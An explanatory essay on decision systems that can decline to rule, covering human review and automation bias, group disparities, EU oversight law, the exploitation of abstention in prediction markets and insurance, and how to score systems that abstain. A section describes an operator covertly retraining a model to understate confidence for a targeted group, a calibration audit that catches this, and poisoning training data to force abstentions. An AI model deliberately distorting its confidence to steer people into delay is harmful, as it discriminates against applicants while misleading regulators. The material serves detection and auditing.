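The results are less encouraging on that measure. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

Reviewers also need time to find mistakes. In debt cases, the Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to the lawsuit. Its staff spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented a judgment.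 Another common fault, found in 10 percent, should have reduced the amount.

The research assistants who did the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours a year. The court has a human review every case but allows 2,000 hours for it, less than a third of the time the auditors would need.

Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review such cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half saw an AI's recommendation on every requirement, with supporting quotations from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. In the 18 reviews where the creditor had requested too much, students with the AI caught 17 and students without it caught 11. Students with the AI also caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had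 avoided. If they had been given only four minutes per case, they might have checked fewer quotations.

This seems to support showing reviewers the machine's tentative answer, but Jain and colleagues found that doing so can backfire. They compared nine kinds of help on sentences where the AI was unsure. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

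The difference probably comes from the cases. The AI in the court study was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, while Jain and colleagues showed raters only the cases on which the AI had done badly. A queue of declined claims is more like the second set. An adjuster should therefore see the evidence the software found, such as the weather records and the invoice, without its guess. An insurer that wants to use the guess as a check can reveal it after the adjuster has recorded an answer.

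### Who gets declined more often

A threshold can treat groups unequally even when it is the same for everyone. Suppose the software handles 900 claims in English and 100 in Spanish.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Right if it rules on everything | 90% | 80% |
| Claims declined | 100 (11%) | 40 (40%) |
| Wrong answers among those declined | 50 | 8 |
| Right among remaining rulings | 95% | 80% |

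The threshold lowers the overall error rate from 11 to 6 percent but widens the gap between the groups from 10 to 15 percentage points. Spanish speakers are nearly four times as likely to wait for a reviewer, and the rulings they get are no more accurate than before. The threshold misses many of the software's mistakes on Spanish claims because the software often makes them with high confidence.

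In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found across five image and text datasets that declining more cases usually raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and even lowered accuracy for some groups. When they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, declining cases improved accuracy for all of them. Designers should therefore fix unequal accuracy before setting a stricter threshold, which may make it worse.

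Later work found a similar problem with software that predicts quantities, such as the cost of a repair. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a minority group's results can get worse as the system declines more cases. But unequal treatment does not always happen. When Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 debt cases with names typical of different races and genders, the AI's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They did not test other clues to race or gender, such as addresses.

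Rare kinds of cases are also more likely than common ones to end up in the review queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three systems on chest X-rays, of which about 3 percent showed a collapsed lung. With a target of handing over 10 percent of all X-rays, the systems handed over between 38 and 48 percent of those with a collapsed lung. That may be right for the patients, but it gives the reviewer an unusual mix of cases.

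Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects people's judgments. They asked 226 participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", without telling them whether their answers were right. Participants correctly identified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when they saw equal numbers of each type, but only 62 percent when 90 percent of the pictures were smooth. The same thing happened in reverse when most galaxies were not smooth.

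This probably happened because participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. If so, an adjuster whose queue is mostly valid claims may start refusing some of them for the sake of variety. Telling adjusters what mix to expect might help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, but they did not test it. Professional adjusters who learn how their decisions turned out may also be less prone to the error than volunteers sorting galaxies.

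An insurer may need data on ethnicity or health to find out which groups' cases its software declines to decide, but EU law restricts such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an exception, previously limited to suppliers of high-risk AI systems, to organizations that use them. The exception lets them process this data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

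### What counts as human involvement in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

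An insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An adjuster with 30 seconds per file and no access to the photographs would probably fail that test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a designer should check the current text.

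In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a score that one company produces and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's final step had counted, the woman could not have found out how the score worked, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

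The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from another company. If adjusters deny nearly every claim with a high score, the score may count as the decision, even though a person signs each denial letter. The insurer's best defense would be evidence that adjusters examine the files and sometimes disagree with the score.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override the output. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, helping courts apply the law, and setting prices for life and health insurance. Software that only assesses storm-damage claims is probably not on the list.

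The EU postponed the duty in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for the listed uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026.

Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for "effective" oversight. An insurer that shows its adjusters the software's suggestions could test them by adding 100 closed files with known answers to the queue, each with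 a deliberately wrong suggestion. The review is working if the adjusters correct 80 of the suggestions, but if they correct only five, they are in effect letting the software decide.

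## Closing the ways the option to decline is exploited

Some failures to rule are deliberate rather than careless. Somebody usually gains money or time when a system declines a case, and so has a reason to make the case look undecidable.

### Planting a flaw to force an annulment

Augur, an early blockchain-based exchange, let anyone write the question for a market. If the people who decided outcomes found a market invalid, every outcome received an equal share of the money. In 2019 one user opened a market on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, at the end of March. Traders could choose between less than $100, $100 to $1,000, and more than $1,000. Ether was trading at around $140, so the middle range looked nearly certain.

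The market's details specified the price at the end of March 31 in Universal Time, but the market expired about six hours earlier. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which analyzed the market as it expired, called this a "design flaw attack". In such an attack, the creator trades between several of his own accounts to make the market look popular. He then sells the near-certain outcome at what seems like a bargain price, such as $0.70, and hopes for an annulment.

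The seller puts up the other $0.30 of each dollar and so holds the two unlikely outcomes.

| Result | Buyer, who paid $0.70 | Seller, who put up $0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle range wins | Receives $1.00, gains $0.30 | Receives nothing, loses $0.30 |
| Market annulled | Receives $0.33, loses $0.37 | Receives $0.67, gains $0.37 |

An annulment costs the buyer about half her money and more than doubles the seller's. At this price, the seller profits on average if the chance of annulment is above 45 percent (0.30 ÷ 0.67). If buyers pay $0.90, he risks only $0.10, and a 15 percent chance is enough for him to profit on average.

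A similar trap had failed a few months earlier. A market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 elections drew more than $2 million in trading, but its settlement date fell before the new House took over. Some sellers bet on the literal reading, under which the Republicans still held the House. Augur's token holders ruled for the Democrats, who had won the election. Reading a question by its obvious meaning makes planting a flaw less profitable, but it also gives the people who decide more discretion.

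### Why the validity bond failed

Augur required each creator to deposit a validity bond and kept it if the market turned out to be invalid, but the bond did not grow with the market. If the bond were $20, a creator who sold 55 shares at $0.70 would recoup it when the market was annulled, and one who sold 10,000 shares would gain about $3,700. According to Binance, the creator of the March market had already opened one for April with a similar flaw.

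*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019) described a second version of the exchange, which set the bond according to the share of recent markets that had been invalid. That discourages careless drafting, because a run of bad questions raises the bond for the next one. But honest creators have to post larger bonds because of other people's traps, and the bond still doesn't depend on how much money is at stake in the market. To deter the seller in the example, the bond would have to rise by at least $0.37 with every share he sold.

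The second version, which launched in 2020, also made "Invalid" an outcome people could buy and sell. If the token holders annulled a market, holders of Invalid shares received the whole dollar and everybody else received nothing. Suppose Invalid trades at $0.28 while the middle range trades at $0.70. The buyer can now see from the price of Invalid that $0.70 is not a bargain. She can also buy one share of each for $0.98 and receive a dollar whether the market is annulled or the middle range wins.

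A creator who wants to hide the flaw has to keep the price of Invalid low by selling the shares he expects to pay out. If he sells them at $0.05, anyone who has spotted the flaw can buy them and collect the profit he hoped to make.

Under this design, a buyer who ignores the Invalid price loses her whole $0.70 after an annulment instead of about half of it. The design also tempts token holders to buy cheap Invalid shares and then vote to annul.

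Refunding the buyer's $0.70 and the seller's $0.30 would have removed the seller's profit more directly. Augur's developers said technical limits prevented them from unwinding trades. Binance replied that the blockchain recorded what each person had paid, so Augur could at least have refunded original buyers who still held their shares.

### Keeping quiet when the default is generous

A party can also gain by leaving evidence out of the file. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this should not help the party if the person deciding knows that the evidence exists.

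Suppose storm damage has cost four policyholders $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. The insurer knows that each has a photograph proving the amount, but not who lost what. It first pays the average, $2,500, to anyone who sends no photograph. The policyholders with $3,000 and $4,000 of damage then send theirs, because they can prove a bigger loss. The other two lost $1,500 on average, so the insurer lowers the payment to that amount. The policyholder with $2,000 of damage then sends her photograph too. Only the policyholder with $1,000 of damage still sends nothing, so the insurer can infer his loss.

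This works only if the insurer counts a missing photograph against the claimant. If it promises $2,500 to everyone without a photograph, the policyholders with the two smallest losses will withhold their photographs and gain $1,500 and $500. A default rule therefore rewards people for withholding evidence whenever it gives them more than the evidence would.

The argument weakens when some people have no evidence. Suppose there are eight policyholders, two each with losses of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and only one in each pair has a photograph. The two with photographs of $3,000 and $4,000 of damage send them, and the other six stay silent. The insurer cannot tell which of the six are withholding a photograph, so it pays each of them their average loss, about $2,170. The policyholder who hides a photograph of $1,000 of damage gains about $1,170, while the honest one who lost $4,000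 and took no photograph receives about $1,830 too little.

Expensive evidence has a similar effect. If each policyholder had to pay $600 for a survey, the one with $2,000 of damage would keep $1,400 by proving her loss but $1,500 by staying silent, so her silence would not suggest dishonesty. The argument also assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, which is a less safe assumption for photographs now that AI can generate them.

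### What courts do about withheld evidence

English judges used the same reasoning long before economists wrote it down. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court told the jury to value the missing stones as the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them and showed they were worth less.

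An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party who failed to produce it. Before drawing one, English courts generally want the other side to have produced some evidence, however weak. Henry Wakelin's widow lacked even that, so the railway company could stay silent without risking an adverse inference.

Since 2015, a US federal court may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. This protects an honest business whose server failed, but it also makes it harder to act against a company whose regular deletion schedule removes records that could hurt its case.

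A stronger remedy is to shift the burden of proof to whoever holds the evidence. At the Danish company Danfoss, men earned nearly 7 percent more than women on average, and employees could not see how the company calculated individual pay. In 1989, the EU's Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate, because the women could not show which part of it disadvantaged them. A 2024 EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies a similar rule. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

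Shifting the burden is unfair if it falls on the party less able to get the evidence, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

An insurer can apply this by listing, for each kind of claim, the expected documents and who should have them. The policyholder should have the builder's invoice, and the insurer should have its own surveyor's report. If the report is missing, the software should not deny the claim for lack of proof. If the invoice is missing, the insurer should ask for it by name, set a deadline and accept a reasonable explanation, such as a builder who has gone out of business. If the policyholder still does not respond, that can justify denying the claim by default.

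### Voters who bet on the cases they judge

An arbiter with money on the result can gain from a wrong ruling, an unjustified annulment or a well-timed postponement. Two newspapers looked for such conflicts among holders of UMA tokens, whose votes settle disputed markets on Polymarket.

The Wall Street Journal analyzed a year of blockchain records and linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). At least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome of more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five (Yellow, *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*). The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes.

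Barron's found conflicts far more often. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes settled over four months. In 36 of them (72 percent), some voters had live bets on the market they were judging, and in every case they voted the way they had bet.

The margin of error for a sample of 50 is about 12 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 72 percent and one in five. Neither figure is settled. The newspapers studied different periods and may have matched wallets to bettors differently.

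Honest voters could also produce the perfect match between bets and votes, because someone who believes the answer is No will both bet on No and vote No. A better test would compare the bettors' votes with those of people who had no money on the same markets. If 90 percent of voters without bets chose Yes while those with money on No kept voting No, self-interest would be the likelier explanation.

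UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket replied that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past 12 months, and that voters lose some of their tokens for voting incorrectly. But UMA treats a vote as incorrect when it differs from the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, points out that this rewards voters for guessing what others will choose. Voters usually settle on the true answer because it is the obvious choice, but they may abandon it if a large holder has publicly backed a different one. When the survey appeared, the top five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes.

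Voters can also move prices without changing the result. In March 2026, Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Devor reports that the odds rose to 96.5 percent after a voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced a Yes vote on the chat platform Discord. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No. Nobody has shown that the voter traded on the announcement, but anyone who knew it was coming could have made money on the swing. Lambur's reply doesn't address this, because it concerns only final outcomes. Pausing trading during a vote would remove the opportunity, but it would also prevent people from selling when they wanted to.

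The case that worries critics most is a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed to one, and the correct response was to wait, but voters chose Yes. One wallet cast about a quarter of the votes, according to Yellow. Polymarket called the incident "unprecedented" and refused refunds, although it had refunded traders after another vote it considered wrong. In August 2025, UMA began letting only 37 approved addresses propose outcomes. That should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't address voters who have bet on the outcome.

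### Keeping arbiters honest

Banning voters from betting is the simplest remedy, but it would be hard to enforce because UMA's voters are anonymous and one person can hold several wallets. Lambur told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion", which offers some protection but is not a rule. A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to voting on markets where he held positions. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, since people who bet on a subject often know more about it, but an exchange could let them submit evidence and leave the voting to others.

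Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, propose making manipulation cost more than it can earn. Voters would commit tokens to a particular market and lose them if a later review found that they had backed a wrong answer. The required commitment is

possible gain from a wrong outcome ÷ share of votes needed to win

UMA requires 65 percent of the votes. If a wrong outcome could earn attackers $1.3 million, the voters must commit at least $2 million. Attackers would need 65 percent of that, or $1.3 million, and would lose all of it if caught. If too few tokens are available, the system postpones the vote or sends the question directly to the reviewers.

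When Liu and colleagues applied this test to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, 24 failed because the possible gain was too large relative to all the tokens UMA's voters had staked. That is less than 1 percent, but the biggest markets are the most profitable to attack. For 99 percent of the others, rewards of about $120 per market would have attracted enough voters if checking an answer cost each voter $1 on average. These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has run the system with real voters.

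The proposal depends on a trustworthy reviewer, whom somebody has to choose and pay. The review would compensate traders from the forfeited tokens but would not reverse a wrong payout. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous markets, because nobody can punish a wrong vote when there is no single right answer. That leaves no protection in disputes like the one over Zelensky's suit, where biased votes are hardest to tell from honest ones.

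Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called its process for resolving disputes "messy" and said improvements are coming. A lawsuit alleges that the process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). Some critics want Polymarket to decide disputes itself, as Kalshi does. This would at least put a named company in charge, though its staff would also need to be banned from betting.

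### Asking for one more document

The company that runs a decision system can exploit the option to decline more easily than anyone else, because it controls the process. An insurer, for example, keeps the money while a claim is open, and legal payment deadlines often pause while it waits for documents.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 valid claims of $900 each and asks every claimant for another document three times. If a fifth of the remaining claimants give up at each request, only 512 are left after the third, and the insurer saves about $439,000 without denying a claim. Each request may look reasonable on its own.

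A regulator could require the insurer to ask for everything in one letter and allow a second request only if the first reply raised a new question. The insurer should also have to record how many claimants gave up after each request and how often the document changed the decision. To test whether a document is needed, the insurer's staff could decide 200 randomly chosen claims without it, then obtain it and decide them again. If only two decisions change, requesting the document mostly causes delay.

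### Making a model look unsure

A dishonest operator can also hide discrimination inside a model's confidence scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without rejecting them. It retrains its model to be less confident about those people while still predicting correctly whether they will repay. The model's confidence then falls below the threshold for an automatic decision, and the lender sends them into a slow review with extra paperwork. Many give up, and regulators see few outright rejections.

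An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. Rabanser and colleagues built such a model from public loan data and targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. Overall accuracy was 91.7 percent before the change and 91.8 percent after it, and accuracy for the targeted group stayed at about 94 percent.

Outsiders can also exploit the option to decline. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who tamper with a model's training data so that it declines many more cases and overwhelms the human reviewers.

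### Auditing the confidence scores

Calibration can reveal the manipulation even though accuracy does not. If a model's answers with a confidence score of 0.65 are right 94 percent of the time, those scores understate how reliable the answers are. The proposed audit looks for such gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The auditor collects reference cases with known answers. The operator locks in its model with a cryptographic commitment, so that it cannot substitute another one during the audit, and runs the model on every case. The operator must also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the scores came from that model. Such a proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, so the auditor never sees the model's internal settings, which the operator may want to keep secret from competitors.

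The protocol next sorts the answers into bands by confidence, for example 0.60 to 0.70, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The auditor announces a maximum gap in advance and learns only whether every band stayed within it.

Checking each band matters because an average over all cases can hide large errors in a small group's scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are in the targeted group, and their scores are 29 percentage points too low. If the other scores are perfect, the average gap is 0.6 points. In the loan experiment, the average gap rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, while the gap in the targeted band was 11.4 points. In a test on photographs of faces, where the researchers lowered the model's confidence about white men, the gap in the targeted band was 32.9 points.

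For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the much larger face model, it took 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. Large language models are even larger, so an auditor might have to test them on a small sample or inspect the model directly under a confidentiality agreement.

The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases, the manipulation became much harder to detect. So an auditor has to guess whom the operator might want to turn away, and complaints from rejected or delayed applicants are a good place to start. A smaller reduction in confidence is also harder to detect, but it helps the operator less because fewer of the targeted people fall below the threshold.

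Failing the audit does not prove intent, because many models are badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say a failure should lead to further investigation. An investigator could ask for earlier versions of the model and check whether the gap appeared suddenly and for only one group.

Passing a calibration test does not prove that a lender is fair. If it never collects data on recent immigrants, its model will be genuinely uncertain about them, and the scores may still be perfectly calibrated. The lender could also leave the scores alone and apply a stricter threshold to some applicants. To catch these practices, a regulator has to compare how often the system declines to rule on people from different groups, how long they wait and how many eventually get a loan.

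### Who profits, and what would reveal it

Before a system launches, its designer can list what each person involved would receive from a correct ruling and from no ruling. Anyone who would do better without a ruling has a reason to prevent one, so someone who would not share in that gain should check the related records.

| Who profits if the system declines? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The author of a flawed question | Bets by the author or linked accounts, similar flaws in the author's other questions, a high price for "Invalid" |
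| A party whom the default rule favors | A missing document that this party would normally have, with no explanation |
| An arbiter with a bet | Votes that differ from those of arbiters without bets, or trades just before the arbiter announces a vote |
| A reviewer who earns a fee for each refusal | More refusals than reviewers on a fixed fee issue for similar cases |
| An operator that keeps the money in the meantime | Repeated requests, documents that rarely change the decision, many claimants who give up |
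| An operator that wants to turn certain people away | Scores well below the model's actual accuracy, or one group that waits longer and gets declined more often |

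## Scoring a system that is allowed to decline

An insurer choosing between two claims systems will probably ask which one is right more often. Suppose it runs both on 100 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. System A rules on all 100 and gets 85 right. System B rules on 70, gets 67 right and declines the other 30. Accuracy over all 100 claims strongly favors A, at 85 percent to B's 67 percent, even though A made 15 wrong rulings and B made only three.

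### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A system that guesses with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average, while one that declines gains nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because developers select and tune them with tests that reward guessing. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

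OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent. A newer model got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model has the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Accuracy tests do not make guessing inevitable. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) wants to reform these tests too, but concedes that developers have made their models better at declining by training them for honesty, even though the main tests stayed the same. Still, an insurer that buys the most accurate system may well be buying the one that guesses most.

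### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The system should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the point at which ruling and declining are equally good. If a ruling has a probability *p* of being right, it earns on average

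*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Ruling has a higher expected score than declining when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is more than zero, where *p* is the probability that the ruling is right and *t* is the target. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *t*. The system should therefore rule when *p* is above *t* and decline when it is below, as under Chow's rule. At a target of 0.75, for example, an error loses 3 points. (The figure of 2 in the 2025 paper is a misprint.) A ruling that is 80 percent likely to be right earns 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20 points on average, while one that is 70 percent likely to be right loses 0.20.

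| Target *t* | Points lost per error | System A | System B | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85 | 67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 70 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40 | 58 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −50 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −200 | 10 | 0 |

The ranking changes at 0.60 because A made 30 more rulings than B, with 18 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. Those extra rulings are worth having only if the insurer accepts answers that are right 60 percent of the time. At 0.90, A does worse than a system that never rules. More generally, according to Ravikumar, a system beats always declining only if its accuracy on the cases it rules on exceeds *t*.

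An insurer can work out *t* from its own costs. In the example used for Chow's rule, an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, so the target is 0.95 and each point is worth $50. A's 15 errors cost $15,000, while B's three errors and 30 reviews cost $4,500. Sending all 100 claims to the adjuster would cost $5,000, so B saves only $500, which matches its score of 10 points.

If wrongful denials and wrongful payments cost different amounts, they should carry different penalties. With the earlier costs of $2,000 for a wrongful denial, $500 for a wrongful payment and $100 for declining, the penalties are 19 points for a wrongful denial and 4 for a wrongful payment.

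The evaluator should set the penalty for an error before the test, because otherwise a vendor can choose the penalty that makes its product look best. Even scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error sets a target of 0.50, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *TIAR*. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for several penalties, with a row for always declining. When Ravikumar re-scores eight models from 2024 on factual questions, always declining scores higher than every model at targets of 0.50 and 0.67.

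### Does it help to tell the system the price?

The 2026 journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether the scoring rule affects which improvements look worthwhile. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that had them answer twice, compare the answers and decline if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, in one case from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a target of 0.50 and the scores included the penalty, the safeguard improved all four scores.

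The penalty seems to explain most of that reversal, because the safeguard also improved all four scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models. But even without the safeguard, every model scored higher when told the rule, and one rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. At targets of 0.75 and 0.90, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard.

The paper concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. This matters less for a claims system, since its operator can put the threshold in the instructions for every claim.

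### What the risk–coverage curve hides

If a system gives each answer a confidence score, an evaluator can calculate its coverage and selective risk at every threshold and plot them as a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve is roughly the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten claims used to introduce these terms, the area is about 15 percent.

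An engineer can use the area to compare two ways of measuring confidence before anyone has chosen a threshold. But an insurer will run its software at one threshold, and the software can perform badly there even if its average across thresholds is good.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that the area also gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If the most confident of ten answers is wrong, that mistake counts at every level of coverage, including the one where it is the only ruling and the selective risk is 100 percent. It adds 29 percentage points to the area, while a mistake in the least confident answer adds one. The paper proposes dividing the number of wrong rulings by all cases, including declined ones. The most confident mistake then adds ten points, and the least confident still adds one. This change substantially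 altered the rankings on five of the paper's six datasets.

A system that always declines has an undefined selective risk, because it makes no rulings. One that never declines and reports no confidence appears as a single point on the graph, at full coverage.

### Measures that need a "should decline" label

Other measures depend on whether the system declined in the right cases. Suppose the evidence does not settle ten of the 100 claims, and the system should decline those ten. System A rules on all ten and is wrong each time. System B declines eight of them, but also declines 22 of the 90 claims that the evidence does settle.

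| Measure | System A (never declines) | System B | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unsettled claims declined | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Precision: share of declined claims that were unsettled | None | 27% | 10% |
| Over-abstention rate: share of settled claims declined | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of settled claims ruled on and unsettled claims declined | 50% | 78% | 50% |

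Recall alone is a poor measure, because a system that declines everything gets a perfect score. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless focuses on recall, because most of the models it tested had high precision. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adds the over-abstention rate, which shows when a system declines too often but gives a perfect score to one that never declines. Evaluations should therefore report recall and the over-abstention rate together.

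Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the system. If half the claims were unsettled instead of a tenth, B's precision would rise from 27 to 77 percent with no change in its behavior. The same problem affects the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses. A system that always declines has an F1 score of 18 percent in the example, but would have one of 67 percent if half the claims were unsettled. An insurer should therefore recalculate both precision and F1 for the mix of claims it receives.

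Balanced accuracy, as *ActReview* (2026) defines it, gives 50 percent to a system that always rules and to one that always declines. But it measures only whether the system ruled, so a system that ruled wrongly on every settled claim and declined every unsettled one would score 100 percent.

*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that inspects power lines in drone photographs, uses the same name for a different measure. This measure averages the share of defective parts and the share of normal parts that the software correctly identifies, and it counts declining as a failure. A score of 80 percent could mean that the software misses 40 percent of the defects, raises false alarms on 40 percent of the normal parts, or declines to rule on 20 percent of each. Missed defects stay on the line, while declined photographs only need a second look. For each of these three types of failure,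 the study found real models that failed mainly in that way.

Even good labels don't show whether B should have ruled on the 22 claims it refused unnecessarily. The evidence settled those claims, but B may have been unable to interpret it correctly. If B would have got half of them wrong, it was sensible to decline. The confidence target accounts for this because it compares declining with the ruling the system would have made.

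### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to get a reliable "should decline" label is to construct a case that can't be decided. Kirichenko and colleagues copied mathematics and science questions and deleted everything before the final question, which removed facts needed for an answer. Few people would dispute those labels. But information is rarely missing so obviously from real files, and a system that detects a missing paragraph may still rule on a claim when two surveys conflict.

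Real files require written criteria, and *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides them for 25 kinds of question about hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The evidence is the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. One sufficiently raised reading is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires at least two readings without such a rise, since a single reading might have missed the peak. If the only reading is not sufficiently raised, the right verdict is "lack of data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds do not apply and the right verdict is "medically ambiguous".

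People and models can still disagree about how such criteria apply. Three AI models labeled the 750 cases in CliniCARE-Bench. They agreed on 556, split two to one on 183 and gave three different verdicts on 11. Clinicians decided only those 11, though a board of clinicians also did a blinded review of a sample. About a quarter of the labels therefore come from a two-to-one vote. If the outvoted label was "ambiguous" and was correct, a system that declines that case loses credit for a correct response. Unanimous labels can be wrong too, since AI models often make the same mistakes, as Kota's three did on Kalshi's questions.

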